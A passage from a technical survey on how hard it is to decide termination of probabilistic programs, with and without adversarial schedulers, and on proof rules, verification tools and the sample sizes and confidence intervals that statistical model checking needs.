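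The program's expected running time is thus finite exactly when Q fails to halt on some input, and deciding whether Q does so is Σ2-complete. Kaminski and Katoen find it counterintuitive that an algorithm can turn every ordinary program that runs forever on some input into a probabilistic program with a finite expected running time.

The constructed program stops with probability one whatever Q does, because each round ends with a fair coin toss that may stop it. So the question is just as hard if we know in advance that every program we are given stops with probability one.

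### Comparing the two kinds of termination

Deciding whether a program stops with probability one (almost-sure termination) is Π2-complete, and deciding whether its expected running time is finite (positive almost-sure termination) is Σ2-complete. Neither question therefore reduces to the other, even though every program with a finite expected running time stops with probability one.

Kaminski and Katoen describe positive almost-sure termination, which means that the expected running time is finite, as "computationally more benign". The imaginary device that answers halting questions can confirm this property with a single answer, by establishing that no Rₙ exceeds some c. Confirming that a program stops with probability one would take infinitely many answers, the same difference as between "less than" and "equal to" in the previous section.

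The advantage disappears when the question is about every input. The expected running time is finite on every input exactly when, for every input, there is a c such that Rₙ ≤ c for every n. The three quantifiers alternate, so no two can be merged, and the question is in Π3.

It is also Π3-complete. To prove this, Kaminski and Katoen delete the line i := 0 from the program above, so that the simulations start from the program's input i. The expected running time is then finite exactly when Q runs forever on i or some larger input.

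If Q runs forever only on input 3, the program's expected running time is finite when it starts from 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the program starts from 4, it tries only inputs on which Q halts, so its expected running time is infinite. If Q runs forever on every tenth input, the program reaches one of these inputs from any starting point, so its expected running time is always finite. In general, the expected running time is finite for every starting point exactly when Q runs forever on infinitely many inputs. Deciding whether Q does this is the Π3-complete problem from the first section's table.

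Katoen (2018) points out in *Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* that almost-sure termination is as hard to decide for all inputs as for one, whereas ordinary termination and positive almost-sure termination are harder to decide for all inputs.

### Adding an adversary

Some programs contain choices that neither the code nor a coin toss determines, such as which of two waiting tasks a computer runs first. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. To cover the worst case, they usually assume that an adversary, called a scheduler, makes these choices. The scheduler sees everything that has happened so far, including past coin tosses, but not future tosses.

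Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, study programs in which each such choice has two options. They compare three properties:

- Almost-sure termination means that the program stops with probability one under every scheduler.
- Positive almost-sure termination means that for every scheduler there is a finite bound on the expected running time.
- Bounded termination means that there is a single finite bound on the expected running time that holds for every scheduler.

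The last two properties differ only in the order of their quantifiers. One allows a different bound for each scheduler, while the other requires a single bound that holds for all of them. Without an adversary, there is no choice of scheduler, so the two properties coincide.

The following program has the first of these properties but not the second. The symbol □ marks a choice by the scheduler, "skip" does nothing, and "exit" ends the program.

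```
x := 1;
y := 0;
while (y = 0) {
    x := 4 · x;
    {y := 0} □ {y := 1};
    {skip} [1/2] {exit}
};
while (x > 0) { x := x − 1 }
```

Suppose the scheduler leaves the first loop after n rounds. The program survives the n coin tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ and then counts down from 4ⁿ, so the countdown adds 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ rounds to the average. This is 2 rounds for n = 1, 1,024 for n = 10 and more than a million for n = 20. If the scheduler never leaves the loop, the coin ends the program after two rounds on average. The expected running time is therefore finite under every scheduler, but no single bound covers them all. (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use a similar program that only doubles x. With doubling, the countdown adds 2ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1 round for every n, so a single bound does exist.)

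### Why two of the questions stay at the second level

There are uncountably many schedulers, so "for every scheduler" is a stronger quantifier than "for every number". Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that almost-sure termination can be expressed without quantifying over schedulers.

Let δ = 0.01. A scheduler has only finitely many possible plans for the first n steps, so an algorithm can try them all. Suppose that for every n, some plan keeps the termination probability at or below 0.99 for n steps. Every initial part of such a plan also keeps the probability at or below 0.99, so these plans form an infinite tree in which each plan has finitely many continuations. By König's lemma, this tree has an infinite branch, which defines a complete scheduler that keeps the termination probability at or below 0.99 forever.

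So if the program stops with probability one under every scheduler, there must be one n such that it stops within n steps with probability above 0.99 under all of them. The same is true with 1 − δ in place of 0.99, so almost-sure termination means that for every δ > 0 there is an n such that every plan for the first n steps gives a termination probability above 1 − δ. An algorithm can check this condition for any given δ and n, so the question is still in Π2.

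Bounded termination is in Σ2 because it holds when there is a c such that Rₙ ≤ c for every n and every plan for n steps.

The argument from König's lemma does not work for positive almost-sure termination, because no finite number of steps can show that the expected running time is finite. The scheduler may still add to it later. By contrast, finitely many steps can show that the termination probability exceeds 0.99, since the scheduler's later choices cannot lower it.

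### Beyond the arithmetical hierarchy

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that positive almost-sure termination with an adversary is Π¹₁-complete. The superscript 1 means that the first quantifier ranges over infinite sequences of numbers (equivalently, functions) rather than single numbers. Solving a Π¹₁ problem means deciding whether every infinite sequence satisfies a condition from the arithmetical hierarchy.

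A game for one player gives a plainer picture. In each round the player names a whole number, and a computable rule then determines from the numbers so far whether the game is over. Given the rule, does every possible play end? This question is Π¹₁-complete. (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana describe it as asking whether a tree has no infinite branch.)

Suppose, for example, that the first number determines how many more rounds the game lasts. Every play ends, but there is no longest play because the first number can be arbitrarily large. If the player had only two options in each round, König's lemma would guarantee a longest play whenever every play ended, and an algorithm could find it by searching. An algorithm cannot rely on this search when the player has infinitely many options.

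Π¹₁ contains every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, but a Π¹₁-complete problem is outside the hierarchy. Suppose we add to the imaginary halting device a second device that answers halting questions about programs that use the first, then a third for programs that use the second, and so on. Some finite number of these devices is enough to decide any given problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, but no finite number is enough to decide a Π¹₁-complete problem.

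The proof turns the game into a program. The scheduler makes the player's moves, but it can choose between only two options at a time, so it picks a number by how long it stays in a loop. Staying for n + 1 rounds means n. After each round, the whole program ends with probability 1/2. Once the scheduler has picked a number, the program takes exactly enough idle steps to add 1 to the expected running time. Then it applies the rule and either stops or returns to the loop for the next number.

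Suppose the scheduler first chooses 2, which takes three rounds. The program survives them with probability 1/8 and, if it does, takes 8 idle steps. If the scheduler then chooses 0, which takes one more round, the probability of survival falls to 1/16, and a surviving program takes 16 idle steps. Each number adds 1 to the expected running time.

If some play lasts forever, a scheduler that follows it makes the expected running time infinite. If every play ends, the scheduler chooses only finitely many numbers, and if it stays in one of the loops to avoid ending the game, the coin soon ends the program. The expected running time is therefore finite under every scheduler exactly when every play ends.

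The result needs both coins and a scheduler. Without coins, a program with two-way choices halts under every scheduler exactly when there is some n such that it halts within n steps under every scheduler, again by König's lemma, so the question is only Σ1. If the scheduler can pick any whole number in a single step, deciding whether a program always halts is Π¹₁-complete even without coins, as Ashok Chandra showed in 1978. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana translate Chandra's problem into theirs and back, which shows that coins and two-way choices together make the termination problem as hard as a free choice of any whole number does.

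The high level also affects proofs. In *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024) give a complete proof rule for almost-sure termination that uses only statements of arithmetic, and they note that arithmetic is not enough for positive almost-sure termination.

### How much depends on the adversary's powers

The jump to Π¹₁ disappears if the scheduler can toss coins of its own. Suppose no single bound on the expected running time holds for all schedulers. Then for every n there is a scheduler under which the expected running time is at least 2ⁿ. A new scheduler can toss a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes n tosses, imitate the n-th of these schedulers. Each n adds at least 1/2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected running time, which is therefore infinite. So when schedulers can toss coins, a program has a finite expected running time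 under all of them only if one bound holds for them all. Positive almost-sure termination and bounded termination then coincide, and both are Σ2-complete.

The scheduler can also use coins that the program has tossed. If we put a coin-tossing loop in front of the program that quadruples x, the scheduler can count the tosses and stay in the next loop for the same number of rounds. This makes the expected running time infinite, even though the added loop takes only two tosses on average. The construction in the Π¹₁ proof avoids this problem because each toss either ends the program or lets it continue, so the tosses give the scheduler no information it could use to vary its choices.

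This probably explains a finding about term rewriting, which computes by repeatedly replacing parts of an expression according to fixed rules. *Dependency Pairs for Expected Innermost Runtime Complexity and Strong Almost-Sure Termination* (2025) reports that the bounded and positive properties "almost always" coincide for finite sets of probabilistic rules, for example whenever the expressions can contain a function with two or more arguments. The choices in one argument can then depend on coin tosses in another.

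Restricting the scheduler can make the questions harder. A fair scheduler may not ignore an option forever if the option keeps coming up. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that under fair schedulers, all three kinds of termination, including almost-sure termination, are Π¹₁-hard. A fair scheduler must eventually leave a loop in which it picks a whole number, so the program can make it pick one without using coin flips to end the loop. The exact levels are open. The 2023 paper gives an upper bound of Π¹₂, the class whose definitions begin with "for every function there is a function".

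A stricter kind of fairness restores the earlier levels. It requires each scheduler to have some number k such that it never passes over an available option more than k times in a row. The scheduler can then be written as an unrestricted one for a modified program that counts how often the scheduler has passed over each option. Almost-sure termination is again Π2-complete, bounded termination is Σ2-complete, and positive almost-sure termination is Π¹₁-complete.

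### Other kinds of program

The levels for quantum programs are the same as for programs without an adversary, because an algorithm can still compute the probability that a quantum program has stopped within n steps. *On the Hardness of Analyzing Quantum Programs Quantitatively* (2023) proves that almost-sure termination is Π2-complete for quantum programs, both on one input and on all inputs, and that positive almost-sure termination is Σ2-complete on one input and Π3-complete on all inputs. The proof for almost-sure termination again uses a program that draws an input at random and runs Q on it.

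Almost-sure termination can be undecidable even when an algorithm can determine which states a system can reach. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025) shows that it is undecidable for such systems when their states are strings of symbols, even if each state has only finitely many possible successors, all equally likely. The proof turns the question of whether a Turing machine ever returns to an earlier configuration into a question about almost-sure termination. If the machine never does, the strings tend to keep growing, and the system has a positive probability of never stopping.

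Adding coin flips can also make termination undecidable for higher-order recursion schemes, a restricted language of recursive functions that can take other functions as arguments. Without coins, termination is decidable for every program in this language. Dal Lago, Fiorillo and Pistone (2026) recount in *On Higher-Order Probabilistic Verification via the Weighted Relational Model of Linear Logic* that, with coins, almost-sure termination remains decidable if functions take only plain values as arguments, but becomes undecidable once functions can take such functions as arguments. The undecidable problem is in Π2, like almost-sure termination in general, but nobody knows whether it is Π2-complete or belongs to a lower level.

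## For which programs can exact answers be computed or proved?

Most of the hardness proofs in the previous two sections use a probabilistic program that simulates an arbitrary ordinary program Q. If a program is too simple to contain such a simulation, an algorithm may be able to answer questions about it exactly. The table lists five kinds of program and what an algorithm can decide about each.

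| Kind of program | What is decidable | How |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Almost-sure termination and exact termination probabilities | Graph search and linear equations |
| A loop that adds random constants | Both kinds of termination | The sign of one average |
| A loop that multiplies by one of two matrices, with restrictions | Finite expected running time on every input | Polynomial inequalities |
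| Recursive procedures with finite data | Whether the termination probability exceeds a fraction | Polynomial memory |
| Linear arithmetic only | Whether a simple kind of termination proof exists | Polynomial time |

### Finitely many states

A program's state consists of its variables' current values and the next command. If every variable has finitely many possible values, as in the parity program, the program has finitely many states. Each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, so the program is a Markov chain.

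Consider a chain with three states, A, B and C. From A, the program moves to B or C with probability 1/2 each. From B, it stops with probability 1/3 and returns to A with probability 2/3. From C, it never leaves. The termination probabilities a, b and c satisfy

a = b/2 + c/2, b = 1/3 + 2a/3, c = c.

Any number satisfies the last equation. The correct value is the smallest one, 0, because the program cannot stop from C. The other two equations then give a = 1/4 and b = 1/2.

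Now suppose that C leads back to A with probability 1/1,000 in each step. The last equation becomes c = a/1,000 + 999c/1,000, so c = a, and the only solution is a = b = c = 1. Any other positive probability of leaving C would give the same result. A program with finitely many states stops with probability one exactly when it can reach the end from every reachable state, which depends only on the graph of possible transitions.

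If there are n states and the end is reachable from all of them, then from any state the program stops within n steps with probability at least s, for some s > 0. The probability that it is still running after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − s)ᵏ. This bound shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the program stops with probability 1 and its expected running time is finite. Almost-sure termination and positive almost-sure termination are therefore equivalent for these programs. In the modified example, the program takes 3,009 steps on average from A.

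The main difficulty is the number of states. Solving the equations takes time polynomial in that number, but a program with 100 yes-or-no variables can have 2¹⁰⁰ states.

### Loops with simple updates

The random walk has infinitely many states, and its exact probabilities matter. Giesl, Giesl and Hark (2019) study loops like this in *Computing Expected Runtimes for Constant Probability Programs*. While one linear inequality holds, the loop draws constants from a fixed list with fixed probabilities and adds them to the variables. They rewrite every such loop as a walk by a single variable x that continues while x > 0.

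The average change in x per round is called the drift. Leaving aside loops in which x never changes, there are three cases:

- If the drift is negative, the expected running time is finite.
- If it is zero, the loop stops with probability one, but its expected running time is infinite.
- If it is positive, the loop may run forever with positive probability.

The fair random walk has drift 0. The walk that moves up with probability 2/3 has drift 1/3.

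An algorithm can also compute the exact expected running time. One example from Giesl and colleagues changes x by +1, 0, −1 or −2 with probabilities 6/11, 1/11, 1/22 and 7/22. Its drift is −3/22. Let f(x) be the expected number of rounds from x. For x > 0,

f(x) = 6/11 · f(x + 1) + 1/11 · f(x) + 1/22 · f(x − 1) + 7/22 · f(x − 2) + 1.

The standard method for such equations gives the general solution

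f(x) = 22/3 · x + a + b · (−1/2)ˣ + c · (7/6)ˣ.

The paper proves that the expected running time grows at most linearly with x, so c must be 0. The loop has already ended at x = 0 and x = −1, so f is 0 there, which gives a = 22/9 and b = −22/9. The loop therefore takes exactly 11 rounds on average from x = 1, and 16.5 from x = 2.

Some loops multiply a variable instead of adding to it. For example, a loop might run while 0 < y < z and, in each round, either triple y or halve it, with probability 1/2 each. The logarithm of y is then a random walk that drifts upwards, so the expected time for y to reach z is finite. If the loop doubles y instead of tripling it, the drift is zero and the expected time is infinite.

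*Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops* (Meyer and Giesl, 2025) proves that an algorithm can decide whether the expected running time is finite on every input for a larger class of loops that includes this one. Each round multiplies the list of variables by one of two matrices, chosen at random. The matrices must be diagonalizable and must commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. After k rounds, the algorithm therefore needs to consider only how often the loop has used each matrix, which leaves k + 1 cases instead of 2ᵏ. For unrestricted programs, the same question is Π3-complete.

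### Recursive procedures

A procedure that calls itself can have infinitely many states even if its variables have finitely many values, because the computer must remember all the unfinished calls. Computer scientists model such programs as probabilistic pushdown automata or, equivalently, recursive Markov chains. An example from Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *On Certificates, Expected Runtimes, and Termination in Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, amounts to this procedure:

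```
procedure F:
    if flag = 1: return
    with probability 1/2: return
    with probability 1/4: flag := 1; return
    with probability 1/4: call F; call F; return
```

Suppose the flag starts at 0. Let p be the probability that F returns with the flag still at 0, and q the probability that it returns with the flag at 1. Then

p = 1/2 + 1/4 · p² and q = 1/4 + 1/4 · (pq + q).

The smallest solution is p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 and q = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. These numbers are irrational, and solutions of larger systems may not be expressible using roots. An algorithm can still decide whether p exceeds a given fraction, because this is a question about real solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities. The algorithm uses memory polynomial in the program's size, but may take exponential time. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a closely related question about recursive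 Markov chains as at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a comparison that may require very many digits when the two are close.

For this procedure, p + q = 1, so F returns with probability one. Winkler and Katoen prove such facts without computing p and q. They guess upper bounds, here p ≤ 3/5 and q ≤ 1/2. Putting these guesses into the right-hand sides of the equations gives 0.59 and 0.45. Neither result exceeds its guess, so both bounds are correct.

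The next step is to guess an upper bound r on the expected number of calls, counting the first. With probability 1/4, F makes two further calls. The first of them takes at most r calls on average. The second takes at most r if the flag is still 0, and one call if it is 1. It is therefore enough that

r ≥ 1 + 1/4 · (r + 3/5 · r + 1/2 · 1).

This holds for r = 2, where the right-hand side is 1.925. The expected number of calls is therefore finite, so F returns with probability exactly one. The rough bounds 3/5 and 1/2 add up to more than 1, but they only need to be tight enough to bound the running time. Winkler and Katoen show that a proof of this kind, using only fractions, exists exactly when the expected running time is finite.

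### Ranking supermartingales

A ranking supermartingale extends this way of proving termination to programs with unbounded variables. It is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to each state of the program. Until the program stops, each step lowers V on average by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

If such a function exists, the expected running time is at most V(start)/ε. In step n + 1, the average of V decreases by at least ε times the probability that the program is still running after n steps. These decreases cannot add up to more than V(start), because V never becomes negative. The probabilities add up to the expected running time, so ε times the expected running time is at most V(start).

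Suppose a random walk starts at 10 and stops when it reaches zero. Each step moves it down by 1 with probability 2/3 or up by 1 with probability 1/3. We can choose V(x) = x, which falls by 1/3 on average in each step, so the expected number of steps is at most 10/(1/3) = 30. This bound is exact because the walk cannot go below zero.

The fair random walk has no ranking supermartingale, since one would prove that its expected running time is finite.

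*Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues, 2015) describes an automatic search for ranking supermartingales in programs that use only linear arithmetic. Termination is undecidable even for these programs, because counters that go up and down by 1 are enough to simulate any ordinary program. But an algorithm can decide whether a *linear* ranking supermartingale exists, such as V = ax + by + c for a loop with variables x and y. The conditions on V become linear inequalities in the unknowns a, b and c, which the algorithm can solve in polynomial time, even with an adversary. The user or another tool must first supply linear inequalities that always hold at each point in the program.

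Proving that a program terminates can be easier than finding its exact expected running time. Chatterjee and colleagues show that even approximating the expected running time is PSPACE-hard for programs with a linear ranking supermartingale, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. The problem remains PSPACE-hard for programs without coin tosses.

If the search fails, the program may still terminate. *On Lexicographic Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2021) gives short programs that terminate with probability one but have no linear proof of an earlier type that combines several such functions. One of these programs runs until x is negative. It lowers y on average when y ≥ 0, and otherwise lowers both x and y. The earlier type of proof requires every function to stay non-negative, but y can become arbitrarily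 negative. The paper relaxes this requirement and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that proves this program terminates.

### Proof rules for every program

To prove that the fair random walk stops with probability one, we need a weaker requirement than a steady average fall. The rule of Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana uses a non-negative function V that must not rise on average and a function U that measures the distance to the end in whole steps. Wherever V stays below a given limit, U must also be bounded, and each coin toss must reduce U with at least some fixed positive probability.

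For the fair random walk, V(x) = U(x) = x works. Suppose the walk starts at 10. Since V doesn't rise on average, the probability of ever reaching 10,000 is at most 10/10,000 = 1/1,000. While the walk is below 10,000, its chance of going straight down to zero is at least some fixed positive number, so with probability 1 it eventually reaches either zero or 10,000. It therefore stops with probability at least 999/1,000. The same argument with any larger limit N gives a probability of at least 1 − 10/N, so the walk stops with probability 1.

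Choosing V can be difficult. For a fair walk on a two-dimensional grid that stops at the origin, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use V = √ln(1 + d), where d is the distance from the origin. This function works far from the origin but fails at the starting point (1, 1), where it increases on average from about 0.939 to about 0.958 in one move. It can be replaced with the potential kernel, a function from random-walk theory that does not change on average in any step before the walk reaches the origin.

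Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that suitable functions exist for every program that stops with probability one. They number the states the program can reach. The probability of ever getting past the n-th state falls to zero as n grows, because the program usually stops first. They build V by adding up these probabilities for widely spaced values of n. The same method shows that an older rule by McIver and colleagues also covers every such program, contrary to what its inventors had believed.

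This does not contradict the result that almost-sure termination is Π2-complete. If an algorithm could check a proof for every terminating program, it could confirm termination by trying all possible proofs one after another. That would make almost-sure termination semi-decidable, which it is not.

The rule avoids this contradiction because it is only *relatively* complete. For every program that stops with probability one, V and U can be defined in the language of arithmetic, and the rule's conditions become true statements of arithmetic. These statements still have to be proved, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can prove every true statement of arithmetic without also proving false ones. For example, if a program draws an input at random and runs Q on it, proving that the conditions hold is at least as hard as proving that Q halts on every input.

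Similar rules cover termination probabilities below one. To show that the probability is at most p, it is enough to find a non-negative function of the program's state that starts at p or less, does not rise on average at any step, and is at least 1 when the program stops. For the walk that moves up with probability 2/3, the function 1/2ˣ works, because its average after one move is 1/3 · 1/2ˣ⁻¹ + 2/3 · 1/2ˣ⁺¹ = 1/2ˣ. Starting from 10, the walk therefore reaches zero with probability at most 1/1,024, which is the exact value found earlier.

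A proof that a program stops with probability at least p may need infinitely many parts, one for each bound p − 1/n. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give a program that stops with probability 1/2 for which no single proof of the earlier kind works. This fits the earlier result that lower bounds are harder to decide than upper bounds.

### Verification tools

*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks proofs about probabilistic programs. The user writes a program, a bound to prove and an invariant for each loop, which here means a formula that bounds the expected final result from any point in the loop. Caesar turns the proof into logical conditions and passes them to Z3, a program that tests whether such conditions hold. The result is a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

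In one example, a loop tosses a fair coin, adds 1 to c on heads and stops on tails. The claim is that the expected final value of c is at most its starting value plus 1. The correct invariant is c + 1 while the loop is running and c once it has stopped. After one round, it equals c + 2 on heads and c on tails, an average of c + 1, as required. Caesar rejects the simpler invariant c + 1 because after one round it equals c + 2 on heads and c + 1 on tails, an average of c + 1.5, which is more than c + 1.

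A single proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Schröer and colleagues use Caesar to check a protocol that sends packets over an unreliable channel, where each attempt fails with probability 0.01. They prove that the protocol aborts with probability at most 1 − (1 − 0.01ᵐ)ⁿ when it sends n packets with at most m attempts per packet. For 1,000 packets and three attempts each, the bound is about 0.1 percent.

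For programs and bounds that use only linear arithmetic, an algorithm can always decide whether a proposed invariant works, but the conditions it has to check can become very large. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through an array of N numbers, tosses a fair coin for each positive one, and sets x to 0 if the coin lands heads. The expected final value of x is its starting value divided by 2ᵏ, where k is the number of positive entries. Writing out every combination of positive and non-positive entries takes 2ᴺ cases, although only k matters.

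Basgöze and colleagues' tool merges equivalent cases in a diagram whose size grows only with the square of N. It also removes impossible combinations of conditions, which reduced the diagram for a program that counts heads and tails from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. They report that verification now scales to 25 participants in a network protocol, up from 5, and to hundreds of array entries, also up from 5.

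## What does sampling guarantee, and on what conditions?

To prove a fact about a program with an invariant or a ranking supermartingale, someone first has to find one. Sampling only requires running the program many times and averaging the results. The following theorem gives a sufficient number of runs. Suppose that

- the runs are independent draws from the distribution of interest,
- every run ends,
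- an algorithm can read the outcome off a finished run, and
- the outcome always lies between 0 and 1.

Let μ be the expected outcome. For any ε > 0 and δ > 0, the average outcome of n runs lies within ε of μ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To estimate the probability of an event, we set the outcome to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then the outcome's expected value, μ, is the event's probability.

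### Where the number of runs comes from

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the outcomes of the runs, and let exp(x) mean eˣ. For any s > 0, their average is at least μ + ε exactly when the product of the n factors exp(s(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(snε).

A non-negative quantity with expected value m is at least c with probability at most m/c, so we need the expected value of this product. Because the runs are independent, that expected value is the product of the factors' expected values. Each of these is at most exp(s²/8), because the outcomes lie in an interval of length 1 (Hoeffding's lemma). The average is therefore at least μ + ε with probability at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

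The same bound holds for averages that are too low, so the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) traces the bound for yes-or-no outcomes to Okamoto's 1959 work.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 18,445 runs are enough, since ln(40)/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4. The table lists the number of runs for other values of ε and δ.

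| Error ε | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 381 | 726 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 | 7,254,329 |

Improving an estimate's accuracy takes many more runs than improving confidence in it. Reducing the chance of a bad estimate from 5 percent to one in a million takes about four times as many runs, while making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

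If the outcome lies between a and b instead of 0 and 1, the number of runs needed is multiplied by (b − a)². Estimating an outcome between 0 and 100 to within 0.01 takes about 184 million runs.

The program's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger program doesn't need more runs, though each run may take longer. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 17 billion states, which simulates collecting 15 different coupons by random draws. The linear equations from the previous section would have 17 billion unknowns. With 100 runs, the tool MODES found that the number of draws within which 30 percent of collectors finish is between 9 and 11. With 1,000 runs, it narrowed this to between 10 and 11.

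These results rely on a stronger inequality, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated output distribution for the same number of runs. After 18,445 runs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the observed share of outcomes that are at most x is within 0.01 of the true probability for every x at once.

### Rare failures

An error bound ε of 0.01 is too loose for estimating the probability of a failure that happens once in a million runs, because an estimate of zero would satisfy it. Lowering ε to one in a million would require 1.8 trillion runs.

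A tester who only wants to show that the failure rate is below one in a million needs far fewer runs, provided that none fails. If the failure rate is p, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000,000, this probability falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995,731, so about 3 million runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. In general, n runs without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, because ln 20 is about 3.

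This test often rejects good programs. A program that fails on average once in ten million runs has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs. A test that allows one failure takes about 4.7 million runs, but the tester has to choose it before starting.

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) automates this kind of calculation for testing Python programs. One of its examples requires that a fair random walk of 20 steps end at 10 or higher at most 1 percent of the time. To catch a violation with 98 percent probability, the tool runs the walk 390 times, since 0.99³⁹⁰ is about 0.02. The true probability of ending at 10 or higher is 2.07 percent, so all 390 runs would end below 10 only about three times in 10,000.

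The paper draws two conclusions from such tests that the calculation doesn't support. The first is that if all the runs pass, the requirement holds with 98 percent probability. But 98 percent is the chance of catching a program that violates the requirement. The chance that a program that passes meets the requirement also depends on how common violating programs are. The second conclusion is that a single failed run proves a violation. But a program that fails in 0.5 percent of runs meets the 1 percent requirement and still has an 86 percent chance of failing at least once in 390 runs.

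### Intervals that miss too often

A tester can fix the number of runs in advance, rather than the error, and then compute a confidence interval from the results. A method for computing 95 percent intervals is sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that probability is.

The textbook confidence interval, called the Wald interval, isn't sound. If a share p̂ of n runs fails, the 95 percent interval is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The formula relies on the average following a bell curve whose width we can estimate from the sample, which fails for rare events. Suppose a program fails 1 percent of the time and we run it 50 times. With probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 no run fails, so p̂ = 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The 95 percent interval therefore misses the true value about 61 percent of the time.

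The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by working backwards from the observed number of successes, k. Its lower end is the smallest probability at which k or more successes would occur at least 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper end is the largest probability at which k or fewer would occur at least 2.5 percent of the time. After 50 runs without a failure, the interval for the failure rate goes from 0 to 0.071.

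The interval misses the true probability p at most 5 percent of the time, whatever p is. Its upper end is below p only if the observed count is so low that, given p, a count that low or lower has a probability under 2.5 percent. Such counts occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. By the same argument, the lower end is above p less than 2.5 percent of the time.

Clopper–Pearson also needs fewer runs than the general formula. Budde and colleagues calculate that 9,701 runs are always enough for an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, while the general formula requires 18,445. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs succeed, so a number of runs that is enough in that case is enough in every case.

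They also explain why unsound intervals can look acceptable. Several common methods reach 95 percent only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. A tester's program has only one value of p, and the method may fall well short of 95 percent there. Even specialists have had trouble telling sound methods from unsound ones. Meggendorfer and two colleagues list a corrected version of the Wilson interval as sound for every p. The same three also co-wrote the paper by Budde and colleagues, which classes it as unsound because it misses p slightly too often when p is close to 0 or 1.

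Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, tools that estimate probabilities by running a model of a system many times. Eight of the tools let the user fix the number of runs when estimating a probability, and five of these use a sound method. In ten of the tools, the user can fix the error and the tool determines the number of runs. Only two of these ten use a sound method, and two others use one that has worked in tests but lacks a complete proof.

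### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Tools that choose the number of runs have a worse record because many of them compute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. If the width depends on the results, this rule tends to stop when the results happen to make the interval too narrow.

Suppose a program fails 10 percent of the time, and we run it at least ten times, stopping as soon as the Wald interval extends at most 0.05 to each side of the estimate. With probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, the first ten runs all succeed. The interval then has width zero, so we stop and report a failure rate of exactly 0. If we had planned for the true failure rate, we would have made about 140 runs.

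Even a sound interval can be unreliable if sampling stops once the interval is narrow enough. Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower when the results are lopsided, so sampling is more likely to stop when the results happen to be lopsided. Budde and colleagues calculated that the intervals then sometimes miss more often than stated. The interval p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) from the general formula doesn't have this problem because its width depends only on n, so stopping when it is narrow enough amounts to choosing n in advance.

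Even that interval becomes unreliable if the tester can stop for other reasons, such as liking the answer. Each interval has up to a 5 percent chance of missing the true value, so repeated checks raise the chance that at least one misses. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if the checks never end, some interval will miss with probability one. This is because the standard intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n samples, while the largest deviations of the average from the true value shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(ln ln n / n). They report that six of seven earlier methods for systems with both choices and chance allowed the full 5 percent chance of error at every check, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

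In practice, the damage is usually smaller. Budde and colleagues computed a 95 percent interval 5,000 times for each of 44 expected values from standard benchmark models. When the tool stopped as soon as a bell-curve interval was narrow enough, the intervals contained the right value 93.7 percent of the time on average and 72.3 percent of the time in the worst case. The shortfall from 95 percent was statistically significant for 16 of the 44 values.

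The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are *all* correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can then stop at any time and for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) constructs one by using the general formula with an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) for the n-th interval. These probabilities add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

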